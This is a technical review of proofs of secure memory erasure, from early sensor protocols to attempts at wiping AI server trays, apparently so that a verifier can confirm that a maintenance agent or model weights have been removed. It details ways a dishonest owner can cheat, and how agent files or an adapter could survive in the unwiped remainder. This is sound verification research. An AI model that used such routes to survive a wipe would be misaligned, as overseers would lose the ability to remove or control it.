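Perito and Tsudik introduced proofs of secure erasure in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. They wanted to load new software onto a sensor and be sure that no old code remained. Their basic protocol has four steps:

1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable storage of all kinds.
2. The device sends them all back.
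3. The verifier sends the new software.
4. The device confirms that it has received it.

The device needs two small routines in read-only memory, one to receive and write data and one to read and send it. Malware can read these routines but not change them. The proof of erasure holds however much computing power the malware has, because no program can store truly random bits in less space than they take up.

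Sending all the data back uses a lot of a small device's energy. Returning only a hash of the data would use less, but it isn't secure, because the device could update the hash as each piece arrived and then discard the piece, without ever storing the whole string.

Perito and Tsudik's solution is a *message authentication code* (MAC), which works like a hash but also depends on a key. They use at least the last 128 bits of the random data as the key. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store everything that comes before it.

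To save computation, the verifier can ask for a MAC over randomly chosen blocks instead of the whole memory. In one example, a device has 5,120 blocks and has failed to store 51 of them, and the verifier checks 512. Perito and Tsudik put the chance of detection at 99.94%, but their formula gives 99.4%. The device would therefore escape detection about once in 170 attempts, rather than the once in 1,700 implied by their figure.

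They tested the protocol on a MicaZ, a wireless sensor with about 644 KB of memory to fill. Sending the random data took 59 seconds, and computing the MAC took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. The verifier can avoid sending the new software separately by encrypting it and using the encrypted software as the random data. Once the device passes the test, the verifier sends the decryption key.

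The proof assumes that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. Otherwise, a second machine could store the random data and supply the right answers while the device kept its malware. Perito and Tsudik suggested that the verifier could jam the device's radio to prevent this.

### Sending less data

Their protocol still requires the verifier to send as much data as the device can store. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010) avoided this in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* by designing hash functions that a machine can't compute with a given amount of memory but can with slightly more. The verifier sends a short random number, and the device has to fill its memory with intermediate results to produce the right answers.

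The amount of computation grows with the square of the memory size, so doubling the memory quadruples the work. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014) describes a method whose computation grows only slightly faster than the memory size, but it proves only that the device has erased 1/32 of its memory. The proof doesn't rule out a device passing the test while keeping most of its old data.

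Like Perito and Tsudik's protocol, both of these need the device to be isolated. Karvelas and Kiayias also proposed a version based on hash functions that are hard to reverse. It requires that a dishonest device be unable to compute the hash function while the verifier is questioning the device, and nobody has explained how to enforce that.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) questions whether the device must be isolated. It proposes timing the device's answers so that a distant helper can't supply them. The paper's proof treats messages as abstract symbols, so it can't give the probability that a dishonest device passes. The proof also misses an attack in which the device deletes data during the test. Earlier questions rule out some later ones, so the device no longer needs the data that would answer them.

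### Timed challenges

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, were the first to prove how likely a device is to cheat successfully with outside help. Their simplest protocol divides the memory into *m* blocks of *w* bits each and has three phases:

1. **Fill.** The verifier sends random data for all *m* blocks, and the device stores it.
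2. **Timed challenges.** The verifier picks a block at random, asks for it and measures how long the answer takes. It repeats this for *r* rounds, with a new random choice each time.
3. **Verification.** The verifier accepts the proof only if every answer was correct and arrived before a fixed deadline.

The deadline can be short because the device only has to look up a block and send it. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so asking an accomplice 150 km away adds at least a millisecond to the response time. Contactless payment systems use the same method to check that a card is close to the reader.

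The security model splits the attacker in two. The local part is the device, which can use at most *M* bits of its memory for the test because the rest holds data the attacker intends to keep. The distant part is an accomplice that has unlimited memory and computing power and sees all the random data and every challenge so far. Before each round, the accomplice can overwrite the device's *M* bits with whatever it chooses. Once the verifier has sent the next challenge, the accomplice is too far away to help before the deadline.

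The device can't improve its chances by replacing its memory contents between rounds. The verifier chooses each block independently, so the contents most likely to pass one round are also the most likely to pass every other round. If their chance of passing a round is *p*, the device passes all *r* rounds with probability at most *p*^*r*.

The protocol doesn't rely on a secret stored on the device, since malware could have read it. But the verifier must know which device is answering, and Bursuc and colleagues suggest checking this simply by looking at the device.

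### The chance that a dishonest device passes

For the random-fill protocol, the theorem states that a device hiding *y* bits passes with probability

**P ≤ (1 − e/m)^r + m(m + 1)/2^w**

**where e = (y − m − w + 1)/w, rounded up**

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | Number of blocks in the memory |
| *w* | Bits in each block |
| *r* | Number of timed challenges |
| *y* | Bits the device keeps for other data, equal to *m* × *w* − *M* |
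| *e* | Number of blocks for which the device must give a wrong answer |
| *m*(*m* + 1)/2^*w* | Allowance for random data that happens to suit the attacker |

This form of the bound applies when *y* is at least *m* + *w*. It assumes no limit on the device's computing power, so the result would hold however fast the device is.

A small example shows why the device must get some answers wrong. If a memory has four blocks of two bits, the verifier can choose among 256 fills. A device that hides two bits has six left, which can be in 64 states. In each state its four answers are fixed, so they can all be right for only one fill. The device can therefore answer every challenge correctly for at most 64 of the 256 fills, and it gets at least one block wrong for the rest.

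The theorem extends this count to fills that match the device's answers in most blocks but not all. Accounting for the many possible combinations of wrong blocks takes one bit per block, so *m* is subtracted from *y*. Subtracting *w* allows for rounding to whole blocks.

Suppose a device hides 1% of a large memory, and the verifier wants a 99.9% chance of catching it. The device might not store 1% of the blocks. It would then pass each round with probability 0.99, ignoring the negligible chance of guessing a missing block. Its chance of passing all *r* rounds is 0.99^*r*, which first falls below 0.001 at 688 rounds.

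The theorem also covers a device that stores the data in some other form, whatever that form is. With 32-byte blocks, *w* is 256, so *e*/*m* is the hidden share minus 1/256 and minus 1/*m*, which is tiny in a large memory. The device therefore fails at least 1% − 0.39% = 0.61% of the challenges, and the verifier needs 1,131 rounds. The last term of the bound is below 10^−50, even for the example tray's 744 GB of HBM.

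| Share of memory hidden | Rounds if the device just omits blocks | Rounds by the theorem, 32-byte blocks | Rounds by the theorem, 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 69 | 66 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,131 | 690 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | No useful bound | 7,122 |

With 32-byte blocks, the theorem is of little use if the device hides less than about 0.39% of the memory. A weaker version still applies, but it guarantees only one wrong block out of *m*, so the number of rounds needed grows with the size of the memory. Larger blocks lower this threshold but take longer to send, which makes it harder to set a tight deadline.

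The gap between 688 and 1,131 rounds probably comes from the proof, not from a real advantage for the attacker. The proof allows for every combination of wrong blocks, including those in which half the blocks are wrong. Counting only the combinations in which about 1% are wrong would reduce this allowance from one bit per block to roughly 0.08, and the same argument would then give about 710 rounds.

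The number of rounds depends on the share of memory hidden, not on the size of the memory. This helps with large machines, but even a small share of their memory can hold a lot of data. On the example tray, 1% of the HBM is 7.4 GB, about 50 times the size of the maintenance agent's 150 MB of files. To catch a device hiding only 150 MB in HBM, the verifier would need about 40,000 rounds with 4 KB blocks.

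### Computing the fill from a short seed

Sending enough random data to fill the memory can take a long time on a slow connection. In the second protocol by Bursuc and colleagues, the verifier sends only a short *seed*, from which the device computes the data to fill its memory. A dishonest device could keep the seed, store only part of that data and compute the rest when the verifier asked for it. The protocol prevents this by making each missing piece slow to compute.

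The calculation follows a *graph*, a set of points called nodes joined by arrows. Each node has a *label*, which is a hash of its own number and the labels of its *parents*, the nodes whose arrows point to it:

**label of a node = hash(node number, labels of all its parents)**

The seed determines which hash function to use. The device ends up storing the labels of *m* particular nodes, and the verifier asks for those labels in timed challenges.

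A graph with six nodes is enough to show how this works. Arrange the nodes in three rows of two. Arrows go from both nodes in the top row to both in the middle row, and from both in the middle row to both in the bottom row. In place of a real hash, use a rule simple enough to work out by hand: add the seed, the node's number, the left parent's label and twice the right parent's label, then square the sum and keep the last two digits. With 17 as the seed, the labels are:

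| Node | Parents | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (17 + 1)² = 324 | 24 |
| 2 | none | (17 + 2)² = 361 | 61 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | (17 + 3 + 24 + 122)² = 27,556 | 56 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | (17 + 4 + 24 + 122)² = 27,889 | 89 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | (17 + 5 + 56 + 178)² = 65,536 | 36 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | (17 + 6 + 56 + 178)² = 66,049 | 49 |

The device has to store the labels of nodes 5 and 6. If its memory has two places for labels, it first fills them with labels 24 and 61, then replaces these with 56 and 89, and finally with 36 and 49. Apart from one temporary place, it needs no more space than the final labels take up. Bursuc and colleagues call this *in-place* computation. It matters for erasure because the final labels wouldn't fill any extra working space. Existing graphs for proving that a server has set aside storage need much more working space than their final labels fill.

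Suppose the device stores only the 36 and uses the second place for something else. If the verifier asks for node 6, the device has to recompute the top row, then the middle row, then node 6. Extra processors can't shorten this sequence of three hashes because each hash needs the result of the previous one. If the deadline leaves time for only two hashes, the device fails. It still passes whenever the verifier asks for node 5, so it passes each round with probability one half.

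In a larger graph, a device might store labels from the middle to use as shortcuts. A *depth-robust* graph limits how much this helps. In the version that Bursuc and colleagues use, removing any *k* nodes, where *k* is less than *m*, still leaves at least *m* − *k* of the nodes the verifier can ask about at the end of a long path. Removing a node represents storing its label, since the device no longer has to compute it. A device with room for only 95% of the labels therefore has to do a long calculation for at least 5% of the challenges, whichever labels it stores.

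The deadline has to be shorter than the time this calculation takes. For the main graph, if the number of labels the device has to store is a power of two, the shortest calculation takes that many hashes in sequence. Building the graph also takes many hashes, so the researchers designed a lightweight version made of many separate 734-node graphs. The device stores the labels of 16 nodes from each. This version fills memory faster, but a missing label can be recomputed with as few as 16 hashes in sequence.

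That is long enough only if the device is slow. A server processor can compute a hash in well under a microsecond, so 16 of them would add too little delay for a verifier to notice over a network. The main graph would suit a server better, because recomputing a missing label would take about 17 billion hashes in sequence, given 744 GB of memory and 32-byte labels. But an honest server would have to compute roughly 2,500 hashes for every label it stored, compared with 46 in the lightweight version.

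The best bound for the graph protocols applies to a *graph-restricted* attacker, one that computes only valid labels and doesn't guess. Such an attacker passes each round with a probability no higher than the share of labels it can store. If it hides 6 KB of malware in a 100 KB memory, 112 rounds are enough for a 99.9% chance of catching it.

For an unrestricted attacker, the bound is much weaker. The theorem guarantees nothing unless the hidden share exceeds log₂(*m* × *q*)/*w*, where *q* is the number of hashes the device can compute before the deadline. In the 100 KB example, *m* is 3,200 and *w* is 256. If the device can compute 15 hashes in time, the threshold is 6.1%, just above the 6% that the malware occupies, so no number of rounds would give a guarantee. Longer labels lower the threshold. Bursuc and colleagues call for more work to close the gap.

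The graph proof also assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which is common in cryptography but unproven for any real function. The random-fill protocol needs neither this assumption nor a limit on the device's speed, so it is the safer choice whenever the connection can carry the data.

### Tests on small devices

In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua made the first direct comparison of these protocols on real hardware. They implemented seven of them on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth.

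Bursuc and colleagues used 71 timed challenges in their protocols. When the memory is filled with random data, this gives a 99.9% chance of catching a device that hides 10% of an 8 KB memory. The theorem gives the same result, since the device must get at least 24 of 256 blocks wrong and so has at most a (232/256)^71 chance, just under 0.001, of passing every challenge.

The table shows how long erasure and proof take together on each device, using the hash function that runs fastest there. The third column gives the share of memory that each protocol is meant to erase, according to its designers' analysis.

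| Protocol | Device must be isolated | Share erased | F5529 (25 MHz), 2 KB | FR5994 (16 MHz), 2 KB | CC2652 (48 MHz), 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Yes | All, but no formal proof | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Karame and Li | Yes | All, but no formal proof | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | Yes | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Yes | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
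| Bursuc and colleagues, random fill | No | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, main graph | No | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lightweight graph | No | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

*Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015) presents the second protocol, which was meant to reduce the time and energy that earlier proofs needed. In these tests, the protocol was no faster than Perito and Tsudik's.

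No protocol was best in every case. Sending the fill was slow on the CC2652, where every message passed through a full Bluetooth 5.2 system, and fast on the other two devices, which used a simpler Bluetooth module. The quadratic protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues did well because the memory was small. When the researchers increased the amount of memory from 2 KB to 8 KB on the CC2652, it fell behind the protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias. Extrapolating from these results, they recommend random fill for a large memory with a fast connection, and the lightweight graph if the connection is slow.

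On the FR5994, the fastest results for the graph protocols used an unpublished hash function that nobody has thoroughly analysed. With BLAKE3, an established hash function, the lightweight graph protocol took 27.2 seconds instead of 9.3, and the main graph protocol took 48.7 seconds instead of 13.3. The 90% figure for the two protocols holds with 99.9% confidence only against a graph-restricted attacker.

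The tests measured speed and didn't include a device programmed to cheat. The devices have between 138 and 440 KB of memory, but each program erased only a fixed area of 2 to 8 KB because erasing more risked overwriting data that the program was using. A real deployment would need a version of the program written for each device.

The results also give reason to doubt timing checks over Bluetooth. On the CC2652, the 71 challenges took about 6.6 seconds, or 93 milliseconds each. Judging from the fill times, the device computed a hash in about 50 microseconds, so recomputing a missing label in the lightweight graph could add less than a millisecond. A verifier could detect that delay only if normal response times varied by less. The main graph would add at least 13 milliseconds, which is easier to detect. An accomplice in the next room could also relay an answer in a few milliseconds.

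### Ways to cheat

Each protocol depends on conditions that the verifier has to enforce. If one of these conditions fails, a dishonest device can pass the test and keep its data.

| Way to cheat | What happens | Condition that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsource | Another machine stores the fill and supplies the answers | Isolation, or a deadline too short to reach the other machine |
| Recompute | The device stores part of a computed fill and works out the rest when asked | Every missing label takes longer to compute than the deadline allows |
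| Compress | The device stores the fill in less space | The fill is truly random, or comes from a secure generator whose seed only the verifier knows |
| Answer early | The device works out its answer as the data arrives and doesn't store it | The MAC key or the challenge arrives after the fill |
| Hide memory | The device keeps old data in storage the verifier didn't count | A complete list of writable memory, and no changes to the hardware |
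| Use the test program's space | Old data stays in memory that the program needs for itself | A very small program, in read-only memory if possible |

**Outsourcing.** A deadline can stop a device from getting help from a distant machine, but in a data centre the obvious helper is the next server in the rack. A signal makes the round trip through ten metres of cable in about a tenth of a microsecond, a delay far too short for a verifier to detect. The verifier would therefore still have to isolate the device by disconnecting the tray's other cables and checking for radio links. Isolation also prevents the device from fetching its old data from another machine during the test, but a copy made beforehand would survive.

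An operator who trusts the hardware can let the wiping program generate random data from a seed. On an untrusted machine this would be a serious mistake, because the machine could keep the few bytes of the seed, regenerate any block on request and use the rest of its memory for other things. A verifier who wants to avoid storing a second copy of the random data can still use a seed, but has to generate the data elsewhere and send the machine only the data, not the seed. The guarantee then depends on the generator being secure.

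The program that stores the fill and answers the challenges can't overwrite itself. Bursuc and colleagues' prototype for the main graph took 3.4 KB, including working space for hashes, which is over a tenth of the 32 KB it erased in a simulation. That would be negligible on a server if the program didn't need an operating system or drivers. A faster hash function can take more space. In Gil-Pons and colleagues' tests, BLAKE3 was the fastest established function in software but added 21 to 25 KB of code, while SHA-256 added 1 to 2.3 KB.

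**Hidden memory.** A device passes if it has room for both the fill and its old data, so the verifier has to count all the memory and storage the device can write to. On the example tray, filling the 744 GB of HBM proves little while the SSDs are still connected. The tray could move the agent's 150 MB to a drive and load it back afterwards. It could also keep part of the fill on a drive and leave the agent in HBM. Reading a block from flash takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond, so a deadline of a few milliseconds would not reveal the read.

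The verifier therefore has to remove the drives or fill them as well. Filling them is less reliable, because their firmware could be rigged to keep data in spare flash. The verifier also has to account for server RAM, processor caches and the memory on network cards.

An owner could also solder in extra memory that isn't in the machine's specification. Perito and Tsudik assume this doesn't happen, and note that no software protocol can succeed against someone who modifies the hardware. A verifier who suspects this has to physically inspect the machine.

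## Running an erasure proof on AI servers

In the tests by Gil-Pons and colleagues, no device erased more than 8 KB. The example tray has 1.7 TB of RAM and HBM, about 200 million times as much, and it can't run without an operating system and GPU drivers. In 2026 Amodo Design tried one of the same protocols, the computed fill by Bursuc and colleagues, on a Raspberry Pi and then on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Based on the results, samdorey estimates that a GB200 tray could fill its RAM and HBM in about 43 minutes. Filling its SSDs as well would take more than 24 hours.

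Both figures come from a corrected analysis. The original post left out part of the requirement that the machine store only labels that take a long time to recompute.

### Reaching all of the memory

A program on a microcontroller can write to almost any physical address. On a server, the operating system gives each program virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. The operating system can also swap data out of RAM to an SSD. A wiping program can therefore appear to have filled the RAM when some of the data it wrote is on the SSD and part of the RAM still holds something else.

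Linux has a file, /dev/mem, through which a program can write directly to physical RAM. Most standard versions of Linux disable it because malware could use it to alter the operating system, but an operator can enable it when building the system from source. Amodo's engineers found that even with /dev/mem enabled, Linux paused their program, moved its memory to disk or shut it down to get memory back. They concluded that the program has to run in the *kernel*, the privileged core of the operating system, where it can stop Linux from moving its memory to disk. If it then takes more memory than the operating system can spare, the machine crashes.

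An erasure proof was tested on a Raspberry Pi 5. The test used a minimal version of Linux, without even the display drivers, loaded over the network at startup. The wiping program was part of the kernel and shared its code for graphs and hashes with the verifier's program, so both computed the same labels. The hardest part was working out which addresses the program could safely overwrite, because a mistake crashed the machine or made Linux kill the program.

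The first working version of the program was slow, but it filled more than 1,900 MB of the Pi's 2 GB of RAM and every address on an attached SSD. It did not fill the SSD's spare flash, and it couldn't reach about 5% of the RAM. The Pi was an easy case because its graphics processor shares the main RAM. On a GB200 tray, the program needs a GPU driver to reach the HBM, and the driver takes up memory that the program can't overwrite.

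### Why a simple fill would take 61 hours

Amodo's larger test machine had a 32-core AMD EPYC 9335 processor and H200 NVL GPUs. The engineers had it compute the fill data from a seed because they expected sending the data to be too slow for a whole rack. They estimated a rack's memory and storage at 500 TB, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link.

The speed of a computed fill depends on the hash function. Most hash functions work best on long inputs, but here each input is only a node number and a few labels, so the engineers compared functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes. BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice on the GPU. On the CPU, SipHash and Dual-AES-PRF were both faster than BLAKE3. Dual-AES-PRF gets some of its speed from the processor's built-in instructions for AES encryption. Amodo chose BLAKE3 for HBM and Dual-AES-PRF for RAM and SSDs.

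samdorey argues that the function doesn't have to be cryptographically strong as long as its outputs are unpredictable without doing the calculation. Dual-AES-PRF may not meet even that condition. It is built from a message authentication code, which is designed to be secure against people who don't know the key, but a machine that computes its own fill has to know the key. Cryptographers should check whether someone with the key can find a shortcut before anyone relies on this function.

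The time to fill a memory is the number of hashes required divided by the hash rate. A memory of 130 GiB, slightly less than one H200's HBM, holds 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. To produce them from a single graph, the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion labels at one hash each, or 2,084 for each label it keeps. It overwrites the intermediate labels. At the 40.9 million hashes per second that Amodo measured for Dual-AES-PRF, the fill would take about 61 hours.

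### Splitting the memory into chunks

A single large graph gives far more protection than the protocol needs, because rebuilding a missing label only has to take longer than the verifier waits for an answer. Amodo therefore split the memory into chunks and gave each chunk its own, much smaller graph. The size of a chunk follows from the deadline:

1. The engineers assume that a challenge and its answer take 1 ms. At 40.9 million hashes per second, a cheater can compute 40,900 hashes in that time.
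2. Rebuilding a label must take more hashes than that. The graph design allows only powers of two, and the next one up is 65,536. A cheater would need 1.6 ms to compute that many.
3. In this design, the number of labels a chunk stores equals the number of hashes needed to rebuild one. Each chunk therefore holds 65,536 labels of 32 bytes, or 2 MiB.
4. A memory of 130 GiB becomes 66,560 chunks, which different processor cores can fill at the same time.

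Smaller graphs also need fewer hashes per stored label. The number grows roughly with the square of log₂ of the chunk's label count. That logarithm falls from about 32 to 16, so the machine should need about 520 hashes per label instead of 2,084. Smaller graphs also take less working space, so the program can wipe a larger share of the memory.

Amodo required 32,768 hashes for HBM, which halves the chunk size. Using different functions for RAM and HBM also makes it harder for the GPU and CPU to help each other cheat.

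The margin between 40,900 and 65,536 hashes is small when the parties are rival states. A core 61% faster than the one Amodo tested could rebuild a label in time, and an owner might build a special chip to do this. Requiring about a million hashes instead of 65,536 would widen the margin and, by the same square rule, add only 56% to the work.

The proof has a limitation that smaller chunks don't remove. The formula by Bursuc and colleagues guarantees nothing against an attacker that doesn't follow the graph's rules and hides less than a certain share of the memory. With 32-byte labels, the tray's memory sizes and Amodo's hash rate, that threshold is about 20%, assuming the formula carries over to the chunked version. On the tray, 20% of RAM and HBM is 340 GB, almost enough for the 4-bit weights of GLM-5.3. Nobody has shown an attack that hides that much, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

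### The 43-minute estimate

Amodo timed fills on the H200 server, using 32 CPU threads and the chunk sizes above, and scaled the results to the memory in a GB200 tray. The estimated fill time was 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. Nobody has run the program on a GB200 tray, which has Arm-based processors and a newer generation of GPU. If those compute hashes faster, the fill will take less time, but the chunks may also have to be larger.

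The challenges come after the fill. They should be quick, though samdorey doesn't say how long they take. At 1 ms each, the 688 challenges needed to detect that a tray has left out 1% of its fill would take less than a second. Detecting 1 GiB hidden somewhere in the tray's 1.7 TB would take about 11,000 challenges, or 11 seconds.

The verifier has more work to do than that, because it has to compute the right answers. It needs to compute only the chunks it will ask about, not the whole fill. At Amodo's hash rate, one core would need almost a second per chunk, so 11,000 challenges would keep 32 cores busy for about five minutes. The verifier can do this while the tray is filling its memory.

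Sending random data would probably be better for RAM and HBM. Amodo calculated two to three hours for a whole rack, but most of the rack's 500 TB is storage. One tray has 1.7 TB of RAM and HBM, which a 400-gigabit link can carry in 34 seconds. Filling the RAM and HBM of all 18 trays over the same link would take about ten minutes. The verifier would need a machine next to the rack that can generate 50 GB of random data per second. Random fill also has the stronger proof, with no 20% threshold.

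Cankaya is more cautious and expects that filling the RAM and HBM of a *pod*, a group of racks that work together, would take tens of minutes with either method.

### Why the disks take a day

SSD manufacturers advertise speeds that their drives can't always sustain. According to samdorey, most 1 TB drives use around 30 GB as a fast cache, and writing slows once the cache is full. Amodo tested a drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second, but its write speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB. Filling the drive took about 1 hour 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second.

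At that average, filling 15 TB takes just under 25 hours, hence the estimate of more than 24 hours. The estimate assumes that the tray fills its drives one at a time and that they are no faster than the one Amodo tested. Filling all four data drives at once would cut the time to about six and a half hours. Server SSDs also usually sustain faster writes. If each drive sustained 2 GB per second, filling all four in parallel would take 32 minutes.

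Computing the hashes would then become the bottleneck. The 43-minute estimate implies that the tray produces about 660 MB of labels per second, and at that rate filling 15 TB would take over six hours. Amodo suggests using the GPUs to compute labels for the disks. Sending random data over the network would avoid the problem, since 15 TB takes about five minutes at 400 gigabits per second.

Faster writing still wouldn't reach the spare flash, so removing the drives remains the better choice. Amodo plans to look at data-centre designs that keep storage outside the compute trays. It is also considering partial wipes, each covering only some of the system.

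The figures so far differ a great deal in how well tests support them:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAM filled on the Raspberry Pi | over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Hash rate for RAM labels | 40.9 million per second | Measured on the AMD processor |
| Filling 130 GiB from one graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the hash rate |
| Time for a challenge and answer | 1 ms | Assumed |
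| Filling a GB200 tray's RAM and HBM | 43 minutes | Extrapolated from the H200 server |
| Filling a 1 TB SSD | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured on one drive |
| Filling a tray with 15 TB of SSDs | over 24 hours | Extrapolated from that drive |
| Memory left unwiped | under 1 GiB | Target, not yet tested |

### When another server can answer

If the verifier wiped and tested one disk at a time, the owner could pass the test and still keep the old data by copying it to a disk that wasn't being tested. The same applies to trays, because the verifier may not be able to see the traffic between them. All the memory the owner could use therefore has to be full at the same time, and the verifier has to choose its challenges unpredictably from all of it.

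Amodo's 1 ms deadline is also meant to stop machines outside the test from supplying answers, but it is much too long to stop them. Cankaya collects response times from manufacturers and earlier research. The last two rows of the table come from Amodo's figures.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Reading RAM in the challenged server | 0.07–0.2 µs |
| Reading another server's RAM over a fast network | about 1–2 µs |
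| Reading an exceptionally fast SSD | 3–6 µs |
| Amodo's deadline | 1,000 µs |
| Rebuilding a missing label | 1,600 µs |

The second row refers to *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), in which a network card reads another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. AI clusters use it routinely. A tray could make at least 500 such reads one after another within 1 ms, so the deadline that stops a cheater from recomputing labels does not stop it from fetching them from the next server.

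A much shorter deadline might stop both. In Cankaya's calculation, a remote read adds 1 to 2 µs, while a network card's response time normally varies by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. The delay would be about ten times the variation. Such a deadline requires software that bypasses the operating system's network code, and a measuring device directly on the server's network link. It would also speed up a computed fill. In 2 µs, a cheater could compute only about 80 hashes, so chunks of 128 labels would be enough. Each label would then take about a fifth of the work.

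So far this is only a calculation. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated a network timing test that can tell one server's DRAM from another's. The remaining work he lists includes measuring real response times, both at the server and behind several network switches.

Without such a test, the verifier can treat a group of machines as one. Cankaya uses the term *response-time domain* for a set of memories that the verifier can't tell apart by timing. If the verifier fills a whole rack at once, no tray has spare room to hold another's data, so it doesn't matter which one answers. The verifier has to cut the rack's links to everything outside it. It also has to fill each tray with different data, because otherwise one tray could use a single copy to answer for all 18. The trays can work in parallel, so a rack need not take longer than a tray. But the network switches have memory too,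 and Amodo hasn't yet found a way to wipe it.

### Other tests of GPU memory

Several other methods use response times to determine where a GPU keeps its data. They show how close the timing device has to be, although none was designed to erase a server.

SAGE, one of two methods Cankaya describes, checks which code a GPU is running by having it compute a checksum. The checksum program occupies all the GPU's compute units and registers, so any other data has to be in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A protected program on the same server, one connection away from the GPU, times the computation. That program relies on Intel SGX, which the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks have since broken, so a verifier who suspects the server's owner can't rely on SAGE.

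TrustCheckpoints/MULTIPASS tests the fast SRAM on a chip. The device has to evaluate a random polynomial, a calculation with a proven trade-off between memory and time. Any extra data the device keeps ends up in slower off-chip memory, which delays its answers. The delay is so small that the timer has to be a trusted microcontroller on its own cable, with timing variations well below a microsecond. Such a test could complement Amodo's, which doesn't cover on-chip caches.

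A much larger delay is easier to detect. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested whether 60 GB of random data was still in an H100's HBM. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier has the data placed in the GPU's memory.
2. At a random time within the next two minutes, it sends some fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU combines these with the stored data using Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory and reads it in an unpredictable order.
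4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

In 550 tests, answers took over 350 ms longer when the data was in the server's RAM instead of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The difference was easy to detect, even over a remote connection. When the GPU also ran Qwen2.5-72B, which was too large to share the HBM with the test data, some of the data moved to RAM, and the delay made this detectable. The test used little power and barely slowed down a model that fitted in the remaining memory.

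The test doesn't prove erasure. An H100 typically has 80 GB of HBM, so 60 GB of test data leaves 20 GB, enough for an AI model with 40 billion weights at 4 bits each. A verifier could fill more of the memory, but a second H100 could still store the data and respond in place of the first. Monfared and colleagues accept this. They use tiny rounding differences to identify which model of GPU did the calculation, but these differences don't distinguish two GPUs of the same model. They also set no cut-off between normal and suspicious times, so they have no rates of false alarms or missed cheating. They state that their measurements aren't a cryptographic proof.

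Their paper includes three more tests, which measure how busy a GPU is. One uses puzzles that many cores can solve in parallel, another long sequential calculations, and the third large matrix multiplications. Other work on the GPU slows its answers, so these tests could reveal an undeclared model while it runs, but not one that sits unused in memory.

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes replacing timing with direct observation. A small extra chip under the HBM would monitor everything the processor reads and writes, and could sign a snapshot of the memory's contents. This would avoid the problem of nearby servers answering, but manufacturers would have to build the chip into new accelerators, and the verifier would have to trust it.

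### What could survive in the unwiped remainder

The *unwiped remainder* holds the wiping program, the operating system and the GPU drivers. According to samdorey, it should be less than 1 GiB if the engineers can build a small enough version of Linux. They still have to work out how to keep the GPU drivers small.

On a tray with 1.7 TB of RAM and HBM, 1 GiB is only 0.06%, but it can hold a lot:

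| Data | Amount that fits in 1 GiB |
|---|---|
| Model weights at 4 bits | 2.1 billion |
| Plain text at four bytes per token | 270 million tokens |
| The maintenance agent's own files (150 MB) | 7 copies |
| KV cache for GLM-5.3 | 12,000 tokens |
| 256-bit encryption keys | 33 million |

The remainder would be too small for GLM-5.3's 372 GB of weights or any other large model. But it could hold a small model or an *adapter*, a compact set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. If it held the maintenance agent's own files, the owner could download GLM-5.3 again after the wipe and resume running the agent.

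The remainder also adds up across machines. If every tray in a rack keeps 1 GiB, the rack can hold 39 billion weights at 4 bits. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs in such trays would keep about 27 TB, enough for 72 copies of GLM-5.3. An owner could split a secret model across thousands of trays before the wipe and reassemble it afterwards.

The machine needs some of this space to run the test, so a cheater can't hide data in all of it. The verifier can supply the operating system and include its unchanging parts in the challenges. This helps only partly. Software isn't random, so a cheater could compress those parts and use the space saved.

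A verifier who can watch the tray can also shrink the remainder by having the drives removed, the network cut and the power kept off for ten minutes. This should clear the remainder from RAM. The only places left to hide data would be the small flash chips in components such as network cards and management controllers, and any memory the verifier doesn't know about.

Memory that the verifier doesn't know about can be much larger than 1 GiB. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a card for cryptocurrency mining, came with 8 GB of usable memory. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, the card physically has close to 80 GB, most of it disabled by firmware and fuses. In 2026 a researcher found a way to enable the full amount. A verifier who relied on the specification would have filled only about a tenth of the card's memory. Data-centre GPUs may not have comparable hidden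 memory, but a rival can't confirm that from the specification alone.

### Which goals the wipe could meet

An operator who wants a clean start between tasks doesn't need this protocol. The operator already trusts the hardware, so an ordinary overwrite of RAM and HBM is enough. The overwrite takes seconds, while the protocol takes the tray out of service for most of an hour.

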